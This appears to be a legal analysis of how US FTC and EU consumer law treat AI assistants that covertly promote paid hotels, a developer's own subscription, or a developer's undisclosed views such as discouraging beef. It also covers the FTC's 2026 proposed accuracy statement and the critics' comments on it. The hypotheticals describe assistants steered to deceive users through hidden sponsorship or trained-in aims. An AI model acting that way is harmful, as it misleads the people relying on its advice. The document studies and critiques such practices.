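The closest precedent for a paid recommendation is the FTC's case against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans, insurance and other financial products. According to the FTC's *LendEDU; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2020), the company described its rate tables, star ratings and rankings as "objective" and "unbiased" while giving better positions and ratings to companies that paid. It also added and removed companies based on payment. Of 126 reviews of LendEDU on the review site Trustpilot, 90% came from its employees or their relatives, friends and associates.

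The settlement required LendEDU and three of its executives to pay $350,000. It also barred them from misrepresenting how payment affects their content and required them to disclose that influence and any material connections. The order was to last 20 years. Manatt's *Pay-for-Play Website Pays FTC Over Fake Reviews, Deceptive Rankings* reports that Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter wrote separately to highlight supposedly neutral recommendations that are really product placement.

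The LendEDU case shows that the FTC considers exclusion as well as praise. An assistant that leaves out hotels because they did not pay would be doing what LendEDU did when it removed lenders from its tables. But LendEDU expressly claimed to be objective, so the comparison is weaker for a travel assistant that makes no such claim. The FTC would have to argue that a plain answer to "where should I stay?" implies objectivity. The search letters support that argument, but the LendEDU case does not settle it.

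### The 2023 warning about chatbots

FTC staff applied these principles to generative AI in the 2023 blog post that summarised the unfairness test. They wrote that generative AI output should distinguish clearly between organic and paid content, and that people should know if a response steers them to a product "because of a commercial relationship". The staff were concerned that users trust machines too readily because the answers seem impartial and chatbots use personal pronouns and emojis. *FTC Outlines Five Don’ts for AI Chatbots*, by Culp, Harned and Rovai, summarises a later post that repeated the warning against unlabelled advertisements in chats and added one against exploiting a user's relationship with a bot.

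Neither post is a safe guide to current policy. Gizmodo's *Trump’s FTC Deletes Blogs Critical of Amazon and Microsoft*, relying on Wired, reports that the FTC has removed more than 300 posts from its website, mostly from the Biden years. The 2023 post dates from that period and may be among them. But staff posts never had legal force, and this one mostly repeated positions the Commission had taken in 2015. Removing it would not revoke the 2015 statement or change Section 5, so the removals are better evidence of what the FTC is likely to enforce than of what the law requires.

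### The paid hotel and the company's own subscription

Case 1, in which a hotel chain pays for a place in the answer, looks like deception under these standards. The answer gives the false impression that the assistant chose the hotels only to suit the traveller. The deployer might reply that people in 2026 expect chatbots to carry advertising, but the advertisements they know from ChatGPT appear in a separate box marked "Sponsored", so they have reason to think that text outside the box is not advertising.

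The deployer could also argue that the payment was immaterial because the hotel was good. The FTC would start by presuming that a false appearance of independence is material. The book experiments offer some support for this presumption, since some participants gave up their book when they learned of the sponsorship. This is better evidence than the much larger effect of the persuasion itself, because it isolates the effect of knowing about the payment.

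A clear label beside the hotel's name would answer much of the objection, but if the payment also led the assistant to describe rival hotels coolly, the label would not disclose that. The 2015 statement counts disparaging claims about a competitor's product as advertising claims, so the FTC could challenge those, but a merely lukewarm description would be harder to challenge.

Case 2, the developer's own subscription, is harder to decide. Consumers expect a company to promote its own products, and the Endorsement Guides require disclosure only of connections that the audience would not reasonably expect. If the assistant and the subscription carry the same brand and the answer reads as a sales offer, a label would add little.

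But a user who recognises the brand and asks for the best way to track receipts may still assume that the assistant compared the alternatives. If the developer has told the model to favour its own product, that assumption is false, and the FTC could treat the recommendation as deceptive even though the user recognised the brand. Leaving out the free spreadsheet is probably not deceptive by itself, since sellers need not mention every cheaper option. The FTC would have a better case if the answer called the subscription the best choice or implied that the user needed it.

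The result also changes if the brand is not obvious. If a bank offers an assistant under its own name, built on the developer's model, and that assistant recommends the developer's subscription, the user has no reason to suspect a connection. The FTC's native advertising statement cites a 2015 case in which sellers of children's supplements ran a website that they presented as an independent scientific resource. That complaint centered on the concealed tie between adviser and seller, as would a complaint about the bank's assistant.

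### When a company promises neutral answers

The FTC can enforce a promise that advertisements do not affect an AI system's answers. When it announced the final LendEDU order, it described an almost identical false claim, that compensation from advertisers did not affect the information on the site. Such an express promise is presumed to be material, so the FTC does not have to argue about what users would infer from silence.

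OpenAI has promised that advertisers do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and there is no public evidence that this is false. To disprove it, the FTC would need to examine how ChatGPT was trained and instructed, not just how it answers. Unlike users, the FTC can demand system prompts and training records. The promise covers only advertisers, so a company could keep it and still steer users to its own subscription.

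The FTC has already acted on false claims about how an AI product works. Workado advertised that its software could detect AI-written text with 98.3% accuracy, but its own tests on non-academic text showed 53.2%, barely above chance. The final order of August 2025 requires the company to have evidence for its accuracy claims, but the company paid nothing. A case against a company that falsely promised to keep advertising separate from its AI's answers would be similar, because the company's internal records could contradict its claim about the product.

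### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The current FTC is more likely to act against a company for breaking a promise than on a new theory about what AI products may do. In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told the agency to review its investigations and past orders for any that "unduly burden AI innovation". As a result, according to Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the FTC has largely stopped suing over what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them. Holland & Knight (2025) likewise sees the FTC as committed to judging AI claims by traditional deception standards.

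The clearest sign of the change is the case of Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that Rytr generated reviews containing specific details unrelated to the user's input, and so gave users the means to deceive shoppers. The final order that December banned Rytr from offering any review-generating service. The FTC reopened the order on its own initiative and set it aside on 22 December 2025. The law firm Skadden found only one or two precedents for this in two decades.

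Christopher Mufarrige, director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, explained the reversal in a March 2026 speech that gave his own views, not the Commission's (Mufarrige, 2026, *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*). He said the complaint had not alleged that the product was inherently deceptive or that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use it to break the law. He also argued that the unfairness claim lacked facts showing likely injury and ignored the obvious benefits of AI.

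This reasoning gives little protection to the deployer in case 1, which itself sells the hidden recommendation and presents it to the traveller. It may protect the developer that supplied the underlying model without knowing how the deployer would use it. The developer's position would be weaker if it learned of the practice from complaints and continued to supply the model. Mufarrige cited an older case in which a court upheld an FTC order against a trademark owner that knew its licensees were misleading buyers.

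Mufarrige's remarks on materiality could help either side. He argued that more information does not always help consumers, who can drive without knowing how an engine works, and that privacy is often a secondary feature that does not decide a purchase. A deployer could argue that sponsorship is also secondary when the price and quality are right. But Mufarrige also praised a February 2026 settlement that requires Express Scripts, a prescription drug benefit manager, to disclose its payments to consultants and brokers who also work for employers. One aim is to limit the ability of those consultants and brokers to steer employers to costlier plans. The clients are businesses, but the conflict of interest is the same as in case 1.

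No FTC action against advertising in chatbot answers appears to have become public by early December 2026. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. A year later it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports the investigation alongside recent cases of AI agents hacking websites. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), citing ABC News, reports that the investigation concerns unfair or deceptive acts, but the FTC has not identified the conduct. A policy statement proposed in July 2026, covered in PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026),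 addresses bias, not paid promotion.

### State consumer statutes

State law can still apply if the FTC does nothing. Every state has a consumer protection statute that its attorney general can enforce, and most of these statutes also let consumers sue. Some require courts to look to federal law when interpreting them. Massachusetts, for example, directs its courts to follow the FTC's and federal courts' interpretations of Section 5, so the guidance on search results and native advertising can matter even in a case without the FTC.

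States can also strengthen federal cases by joining them. Colorado sued the landlord Greystar together with the FTC over misleading rents, and in December 2025 Greystar agreed to pay $23 million to consumers and $1 million to the state. That same month, 21 states and the District of Columbia joined the FTC's case against Uber over its subscription practices and asked for civil penalties. State remedies have mattered more since 2021, when the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the FTC could not recover consumers' money through its usual route to federal court.

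Some state laws address bots specifically but do not cover who sponsors them. California makes it unlawful to conceal that a chatbot is a bot in certain dealings, and Culp and colleagues note that a breach may expose a company to claims from consumers or competitors. That rule would not require disclosure of the hotel's payment in case 1, so a claimant would have to rely on the state's general ban on deceptive practices.

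## Misleading and hidden commercial practices in European Union law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (UCPD) plays roughly the same role in the European Union as Section 5 does in the United States. It gives regulators less discretion, because it defines misleading conduct in some detail and lists practices that are always unfair. Each member state has written the Directive into its own law, and national courts can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret the Directive. The UCPD also binds companies outside the EU that target EU consumers, according to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the UCPD.

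### Traders, products and decisions

A "trader" is anyone acting for business purposes, or in the name or on behalf of someone who is. A company that runs an assistant as a business meets this definition even if its users pay nothing. A "commercial practice" is any act, omission or communication by a trader that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. Services and digital content count as products, so the hotel room, the receipts subscription and the assistant itself are all products.

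It can be unclear whether the UCPD covers a company that promotes another trader's products. In *RLvS* (C-391/12, 2013), a German newspaper had printed sponsored articles without the word "advertisement", which local law required. The Court held that the UCPD did not govern the publisher's conduct, because the articles promoted the sponsors' products and not the newspaper. The deployer of a travel assistant that sells recommendations to a hotel chain could argue that it, too, merely publishes what the chain pays for. But the Court accepted that a company promoting products on another trader's behalf can be responsible along with that trader, and the travel assistant looks more like an agent than a newspaper does.

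Most of the UCPD's rules apply only if the practice is likely to make the average consumer take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. In *Trento Sviluppo* (C-281/12, 2013), the Court held that this term also covers decisions directly related to a purchase, such as entering a shop. Clicking through from the assistant's answer to the hotel's booking page probably counts, even if the traveller then books elsewhere.

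The trader's intentions matter little in deciding whether a practice is misleading. In *CHS Tour Services* (C-435/11, 2013), an Austrian travel agency had advertised certain hotels in its brochure as exclusive to it. Its contracts with the hotels guaranteed this exclusivity, but the hotels broke them. The Court held that the brochure could be misleading even though the agency had taken care to make it accurate.

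### Cognitive biases and the average consumer

EU law defines the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. This standard resembles the reasonable consumer in the FTC's test, and psychologists have long objected that real buyers are less careful. The Court of Justice addressed that objection in *Compass Banca* (C-646/22) in November 2024.

Compass Banca, an Italian lender, offered customers personal loans together with insurance unrelated to the loan. Italy's competition authority treated this as an aggressive practice, a category of the UCPD that concerns pressure more than deception. One worry was framing, where the way a seller presents an offer changes how people respond to it. Customers who saw the two contracts together might believe they could not have the loan without the insurance. An Italian court asked whether the law should assume that consumers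 have such weaknesses.

The Court of Justice kept the traditional definition but added that it does not rule out cognitive biases that impair a person's decisions. An authority must show that the practice, in the circumstances of the case, was likely to materially distort the behaviour of a reasonably careful consumer, and the existence of a known bias is not enough to show this. Offering the loan and the insurance together was not unfair in itself.

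The judgment allows for evidence like the book experiments, in which hidden persuasion swayed ordinary adults with hardly any false statements. A regulator would still have to show that the finding applies to the practice under investigation, ideally by testing the travel assistant with and without the paid instruction. Consumer groups want more than this, and BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist from the European consumer organisation, calls for a new definition of the average consumer.

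### Misleading actions, omissions and the blacklist

A trader commits a misleading action by giving false information, or by presenting true information in a way that is likely to deceive, about matters such as the price, the main characteristics of the product or the trader's motives. A trader commits a misleading omission by leaving out, hiding or obscuring information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, or by failing to make the commercial intent of a practice clear when the context does not reveal it. Either practice counts as misleading only if it is likely to affect the consumer's transactional decision.

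Practices on the blacklist in Annex I of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) are banned whether or not they affect consumers' decisions. Entry 11 bans using editorial content in the media to promote a product when a trader has paid for the promotion and the content does not make this clear. The Court of Justice held in *Peek & Cloppenburg* (C-371/20, 2021) that payment need not be money. In that case, a fashion retailer had let a magazine use its photographs free of charge for an article about a shopping event, which could count as payment.

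Entry 11a, in force since May 2022, fits assistants better. It bans providing search results without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or payments made specifically for a higher ranking. The recitals of the amending directive, which explain its purpose, extend this to comparison sites and indirect payment, such as a higher commission on each sale. An ordinary listing fee doesn't count unless it buys a better position.

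EU lawmakers agreed on this entry in 2019 with lists of results in mind, but it arguably also covers recommendations from an AI assistant. A request for a hotel in Lisbon is a search query in the ordinary sense, and the UCPD defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology produces it. An assistant that names a hotel first gives it prominence. The argument is stronger for an assistant that looks up hotels before it answers than for one that writes from its training alone, where it is less clear that a search has taken place. No judgment of the Court appears to settle the question.

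### The hotel and the subscription under the UCPD

If entry 11a applies, case 1 is easy. The chain paid for better placement and the answer did not disclose it, so the practice would be unfair regardless of whether the hotel was good or the traveller cared. The deployer could not argue that the omission was immaterial, as it could try to do before the FTC.

If a court decides that an assistant's answer is not a search result, the authority can rely on the rule on omissions, because the answer reads like impartial advice and nothing in the context reveals the payment. The authority would have to show that the omission was likely to affect the traveller's decision, and the book experiments and *Compass Banca* would help it do so. It would need the same general rules if the deployer labelled the hotel properly but also had the assistant describe rival hotels without enthusiasm. True but slanted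 descriptions can mislead through their overall presentation, though the authority would have to prove the slant.

The two blacklist entries do not fit case 2, because nobody paid the developer to recommend its own subscription. That leaves the duty to make commercial intent clear, and the developer will reply that everybody knows who makes the assistant. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted a similar defence in 2021 for influencers who promoted their own businesses, where the commercial purpose was obvious from the circumstances. The defence is weaker in case 2 because the user asked for the best way to track receipts, whereas an influencer's followers have not asked for a comparison.

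If the assistant searches among products from several sellers, the trader must also explain the main parameters that determine the ranking, and a preference for the developer's own products would surely be one of them. General search engines are exempt because another EU regulation imposes a similar duty on them. An assistant that told the user it had no stake in the choice would also come close to the blacklisted practice of creating the false impression that a trader is not acting for business purposes.

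### A view that promotes no product

The UCPD probably does not cover case 3, the argument against beef in a lasagne recipe. The developer is a trader, but the argument is not directly connected with the sale of anything, and the recitals exclude practices carried out mainly for purposes other than influencing decisions about products. Lentils are a product, but a developer that neither sells them nor takes money from anyone who does has a weaker connection to a sale than the newspaper in *RLvS* had.

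The recipe would be an advertisement if a product seller were responsible for the argument, for example if the developer owned a plant-based food company or a lentil producers' association had paid for the argument. The rules for the paid hotel would then apply.

The assistant is itself a product, so the rules can also apply, less obviously, to what its developer says or omits about it. A developer that advertises its assistant as neutral while training it to argue against meat makes a false claim about one of the assistant's main characteristics. If the developer makes no claim of neutrality, an authority would have to argue that consumers need to know about the slant when deciding whether to subscribe or keep using the assistant. That argument seems weak for a remark about beef, since few people would cancel over it. It would be stronger for a hidden political slant in an assistant that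 someone consults every day.

### Advertising labels under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation on online intermediaries, requires online platforms to label each advertisement clearly and in real time. They must also say on whose behalf it is shown, who paid for it, and the main reasons the user is seeing it. The definition of an advertisement includes paid messages with no commercial aim, so it would cover a campaign that paid to spread a view.

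The rule applies to online platforms, services that store information from users and spread it to the public. A chatbot's answer goes to one person, so an ordinary chatbot is probably not a platform. Grok's public replies on X do appear on a platform, so a paid message among them would need a label.

ChatGPT may also fall under the DSA as a search engine. OpenAI reported an average of about 120 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. The Commission can designate a search engine as "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and in early 2026 it was still assessing whether to designate ChatGPT. Designation would require OpenAI to carry out risk assessments, undergo outside audits and keep a public archive of advertisements. It would not require OpenAI to label advertisements, because the DSA places that duty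 on platforms and not on search engines. The UCPD therefore matters more than the DSA for labelling a paid hotel recommendation.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would keep and add

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed to repeal the UCPD and replace it with the Digital Fairness Act, a regulation that would apply directly in all 27 member states. The Commission says the UCPD's principles still work but date from a market without influencers, personalisation or an economy built on attention. The proposal would keep the general ban on unfair practices, the rules on misleading and aggressive conduct, and the blacklist. The analysis of the hotel and the subscription would also carry over, including its uncertainties.

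The proposal also writes some existing interpretations into law. For example, continuing to use a service would expressly count as a transactional decision (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). This would strengthen the argument that an assistant's hidden slant can matter under consumer law even if the user never buys anything.

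A new chapter on digital fairness contains nearly twenty further duties, and breaking any of them would be unfair in itself, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The broadest is Article 10, which would ban online interfaces that are likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The DSA has a similar ban, but it covers only platforms and excludes whatever the UCPD already regulates. SVRV, a German advisory council on consumer affairs, had complained in *Perspectives for a Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that nobody could tell which cases the DSA ban still covered. Article 10 would bind every trader with an online interface, including one that deploys a chatbot.

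A chatbot's sentences may or may not count as part of its interface. If they do, Article 10 could cover its lukewarm description of a rival hotel. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the blacklist would grow to 62 entries, ten of which concern manipulative designs, such as giving a false impression of scarcity.

The new rules on influencers require the words "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration" on every paid post. They apply to traders who use their popularity with an audience, which describes a person with followers better than an AI assistant. The proposal restricts personalised persuasion only narrowly. It bans advertising based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses sensitive data such as health or religion. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission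 had preferred a wider ban on advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities in its impact assessment, but that the article does not include this ban. Subject to the general rules, a trader could apparently still infer from an adult's chats that the adult was short of money and use this to choose an advertisement.

### AI agents that earn a commission

The proposal's most specific rules on AI concern software that can conclude contracts or otherwise act for a consumer with legal effect, without human intervention. On first use, the consumer would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a certain price) or none. If the trader offering the agent receives a payment for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest involving the seller, it would have to ensure that the agent discloses this and gets the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer chose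 to confirm nothing. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by lawyers at William Fry, points out that an agent funded by commissions would have to ask for confirmation each time, whereas one funded by subscriptions could simply buy.

The lawyers call this clause a duty of loyalty, but it requires less than that. The agent could still propose the worse hotel if it disclosed the commission and the traveller agreed. The clause requires that disclosure at the moment of decision. In the book experiments, about one in seven of those who had kept their book after persuasion gave it up once they learned of the sponsorship. A confirmation step might have an effect of about that size, perhaps a larger one when buyers are spending their own money, and most buyers would still go ahead.

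These rules do not cover an assistant that can only talk. In case 1, the traveller gets a list of hotels and books elsewhere, so the clause does not apply. It would apply if the assistant could also make the booking and offered to. Case 2 depends on whether a developer that proposes its own subscription has a conflict of interest with the seller when the developer is itself the seller. The purpose of the clause suggests that it does, and Parliament could easily make this explicit. Financial services are exempt, which is unfortunate because models in the tests by Wu and colleagues readily promoted payday loans.

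Dolejš reports that Christoph Busch, a law professor in Osnabrück, regards the articles on agents as the most innovative part of the proposal and says that disclosure should keep agents from becoming "double agents". The impact assessment draws on Busch's research, so he is not an entirely independent judge of the proposal.

### Enforcement by the Commission

The Commission currently helps national authorities coordinate consumer cases but cannot enforce the rules itself (Xinhua, *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers*, 2026). A companion proposal would let it investigate large cross-border infringements and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. Companies outside the EU would need a legal representative inside it. In coordinated cases, national authorities would keep their current powers, under which the maximum fine must be at least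 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the real reason for replacing the directive is to allow central enforcement, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly.

For hidden advocacy, this could matter more than any of the new duties. The main obstacle in case 1 is finding out about the payment, and one well-staffed authority with access to system prompts and contracts is more likely to do so than 27 authorities that must agree to act together. In a policy brief from before the proposal, DSA Observatory (2026) went further, arguing that traders should have to explain themselves and disclose evidence once there is some sign of an unfair practice, because companies can hide such practices in the design of a service.

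### Objections and progress

Digital rights groups object mainly to how much the proposal leaves to the user. Article 17 recognises that autoplay, endless scrolling and certain AI interactions can encourage compulsive use, but largely requires companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected this, partly to avoid disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects to that decision, citing the Commission's own consultation, in which 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. Respondents to such consultations are not a representative sample of the public. However, the fear of a new cookie banner, which Ströbele Romero (2026) also raises in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, is reasonable, because an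 agent that asks for confirmation whenever it would earn a commission could train its users to click yes.

Industry made the opposite complaint before the proposal appeared. In a joint letter of March 2026, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) and other signatories warned of prescriptive design rules and duplication, and argued that the Commission's 2024 review of consumer law came too early to account for the DSA and the AI Act. The Commission has partly addressed this point, since the DSA prevails where it overlaps with the proposal. Busch, in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), thinks the proposal covers precisely what the DSA and the AI Act leave out, including AI shopping agents. The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, including the value of lost time.

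Sibony and colleagues welcome the Commission's proposed power to update the list of banned digital designs without new legislation, but would extend it to the whole blacklist. With the extended power, the Commission could amend entry 11a to mention AI assistants explicitly, which would remove the doubt about case 1 with little difficulty.

The proposal is at the start of the ordinary legislative procedure. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must each settle on a position and then agree on a common text. The rules would apply 12 months after the final version enters into force. They are expected to apply fully by 2030 at the latest, according to a timetable that accompanies Busch and colleagues' comments.

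## Undisclosed aims trained into a model: the FTC's 2026 deception theory

In case 3, the assistant argues against beef because its developer thinks people should eat less meat. Nobody pays for the argument or earns anything from it, so the rules on hidden advertising hardly apply. On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a theory under which such an assistant might still deceive its users. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concerns companies that secretly steer their AI systems towards aims users did not ask for and would not expect.

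The proposed statement would explain how the FTC interprets Section 5, without creating new legal duties. The comment period closed on 31 July. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have adopted, revised or withdrawn the statement.

The idea came from the White House. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies to AI models and to state laws that require changes to the models' "truthful outputs". A July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", had already barred federal agencies from buying models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. When the FTC (2026) announced the proposal, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, asked businesses and consumers for their experiences of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

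### The FTC's argument

The theory has five premises:

1. AI companies tell consumers, expressly or by implication, that their systems aim to produce the best output possible within technical and resource limits.
2. Consumers rely on this and reasonably expect answers that no hidden aim has distorted.
3. A company deliberately designs or trains its system to pursue some other aim.
4. The company does not disclose that aim clearly enough to change what users expect.
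5. The difference is material, so it is likely to affect a consumer's decision, such as which assistant to pay for or whether to act on an answer.

If all five are true, the FTC considers the company's conduct deceptive, whatever its motive. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) quotes one of the FTC's examples, a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct what the company sees as "historical injustices".

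The theory does not cover errors caused by a model's technical limits, such as an invented court case, because the model is not pursuing another aim. A company that understates how often these errors happen may still be deceiving its customers. In a footnote that the ACLU (2026) quotes, the FTC also exempts refusals to produce content that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech clearly does not protect, reasoning that consumers would not expect a system to produce it. The footnote also exempts limits that a company imposes for cybersecurity. The FTC accepts that AI systems usually pursue several aims at once and that consumers often expect them to.

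A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aim, but PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that a disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough, and that a single notice later buried in fine print probably would not be either. The further a system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice has to be. The developer in case 3 therefore could not rely on a sentence deep in its published specification.

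### What companies promise

The FTC quotes companies' marketing to show that they promise the best possible output, including xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion" and Anthropic's description of Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". The most detailed criticism of this step comes from Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) accepts much of the proposal: that Section 5 covers AI products, that a company's motive is irrelevant, that disclosures must be clear and prominent, and that hallucinations differ from deliberate steering. Sayyed objects to how the agency turns these principles into an industry-wide rule.

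Much of the marketing is puffery, which is vague or exaggerated praise that ordinary consumers do not take literally. Sayyed's examples include the slogan "Like an expert in your pocket." Under its own deception test, the FTC can find an implied claim from the advertisement alone only if the wording makes the claim reasonably clear. Otherwise it needs evidence of how consumers understand the advertisement, such as a survey. Sayyed wants that evidence for each company and each claim. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, examined what the major AI providers say about their products and concluded that the FTC may have no viable basis for a case.

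The digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out in their *Comments* (2026) that "truth-seeking" and "safe, accurate, and secure" are different promises. They say developers compete on such differences and consumers choose between them. This is a good argument against reading the same promise into every AI company's marketing, but it does not help a company that makes a specific promise and breaks it. LendEDU called its rankings "objective" while selling places in them. A developer that advertised its assistant as neutral about food while training it to discourage eating meat would be in a similar position.

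### What users expect

The FTC's main evidence about consumers is a figure from a Forbes column, based on research by Anthropic, that over 90% of users do not check AI answers. Sayyed replies that this may show reliance but does not show what people believe the developer trained the system to do. Someone who cooks from an assistant's recipe without checking it may not have thought about why the assistant chose it. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF note that the FTC cites no survey or complaints data on this point, although it requires advertisers to have evidence for their claims.

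The critics do not have much evidence either. The ACLU argues that consumers may reasonably expect AI systems to comply with anti-discrimination law, and cites a British survey in which 91% of adults thought AI should treat people fairly. The survey shows what people want from AI, which may differ from what they think they are getting. Sayyed suggests that before finalising the statement, the FTC should find out what companies promise, what consumers expect and whether the steering happens at all, either by using its power to demand information from companies or by holding a formal rulemaking.

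Whether companies secretly train models to distort facts is open to question. According to Sayyed, the FTC's central evidence that they do is one news report about an Anthropic employee's remarks.

### What counts as steering

A model that can only continue text is not yet a usable assistant, so developers train it further and must choose which answers to reward. The three digital rights groups conclude that developers have no purely factual version of a model to return to. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) likewise argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems. The FTC cannot define steering as any departure from an untouched model, and it concedes in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw".

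Sayyed adds that many requests, such as those for marriage advice, a persuasive essay or a lasagne recipe, have no single accurate answer. Sayyed would confine the theory to verifiable claims about matters such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it was supposed to.

The problem is more with the FTC's wording than with its theory. The FTC could use training records to show that a developer rewarded a model for discouraging people from eating meat, without having to know what the best lasagne is. It would then need to determine whether the developer had misled users about that aim. The word "accuracy" suggests that the FTC would compare answers with the truth, when it could compare a company's stated aims with its real ones.

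The FTC's examples are also one-sided. They include "equity", "historical injustices" and "left-wing ideology", while the exemptions cover refusals and cybersecurity. Sayyed argues that a user whose request fails because of an undisclosed safety rule has been steered just as much as one whose answer reflects an undisclosed commitment to equity. The FTC could reply that people expect safety rules, and that a refusal is at least visible, but it would need evidence about those expectations too. The FTC could have made its examples more balanced by including Grok's remarks about South Africa in May 2025, which followed an unannounced change to its prompt.

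Sayyed proposes replacing these examples with a politically neutral rule. An undisclosed aim would be deceptive only if it materially conflicted with an expectation that the FTC could prove consumers had.

### Whether the hidden aim is material

The FTC considers the companies' promises material because consumers use them to judge whether a system suits their purpose. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the agency's concern that people may pay for a service that does not behave as advertised, or get worse answers because of a developer's "hidden agenda".

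Sayyed agrees that a hidden agenda may well matter to consumers, but thinks the FTC should have to prove that it does. The agency presumes that claims about central features such as performance or safety are material, but does not presume this of every implied claim. It promises "special caution" with other claims, which Sayyed considers particularly important if the hidden aim affects only some answers on contested topics.

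The FTC has also said it will look closely before bringing a case about a product that is cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, because competition tends to discourage deception about such products. Sayyed thinks this describes many AI assistants, which people use constantly and can compare side by side. The argument works better for quality than for hidden aims, because a user can tell whether a lasagne tastes good but not why the assistant recommended it.

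The demand for disclosure creates another difficulty. The ACLU objects that the standard is so open-ended that it would give the FTC wide discretion over developers' editorial decisions. The Constitution also limits what the government can make a company say about contested matters. The FTC could more easily defend asking the developer in case 3 to state that it trains its assistant to favour plant-based meals than requiring it to admit that the assistant puts ideology before accuracy.

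### The objection that the FTC would be judging viewpoints

Civil liberties groups rely mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court decision on Texas and Florida laws that restricted how large social media platforms could moderate posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but said that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. Texas wanted to correct feeds it thought were biased against conservatives. The Court answered that deciding "the right balance of private expression" was not the government's job.

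The ACLU argues that a developer makes the same sort of editorial decision when it chooses what its model should and should not say. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF ask readers to imagine an agency ordering newspapers with an undisclosed ideology to change their editing or print a prominent disclaimer, because newspapers claim to report the truth. They add that a future FTC could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines. The comparison with newspapers has some basis, since the Cato Institute reports that the FTC used much the same reasoning in February 2026 to warn Apple News that its choice of stories might deceive users.

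The three groups go too far when they call the proposal a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before anyone has spoken. They cite *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which a state commission threatened prosecution to stop distributors from selling books it disliked. The FTC has not listed any outputs that developers must suppress, and a developer could disclose the aim and leave its model unchanged. Still, a vague threat of enforcement may well make developers avoid contested positions.

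The FTC has avoided judging bias before. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), who work at a technology policy think tank, recall in *Comments of TechFreedom* a 2004 petition that asked the agency to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, then the FTC's chairman, declined because nobody could evaluate the complaint without evaluating the news. Encyclopedias have made bolder promises than AI companies do, such as the *Encyclopedia Americana*'s 1922 promise to be free of political, religious and social bias "of any kind". Szóka and colleagues conclude that the FTC cannot police claims of objectivity without regulating objectivity itself.

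The case for the proposal starts with people's growing dependence on AI systems. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of these systems becomes a consumer protection issue when people turn to them for financial, legal and medical guidance. ACT, a trade association for app developers, supports enforcement against companies that knowingly market a product materially different from the one they describe, but does not want the FTC to dictate how companies design AI. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to answer the constitutional objection by saying that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect, rather than editorial judgment.

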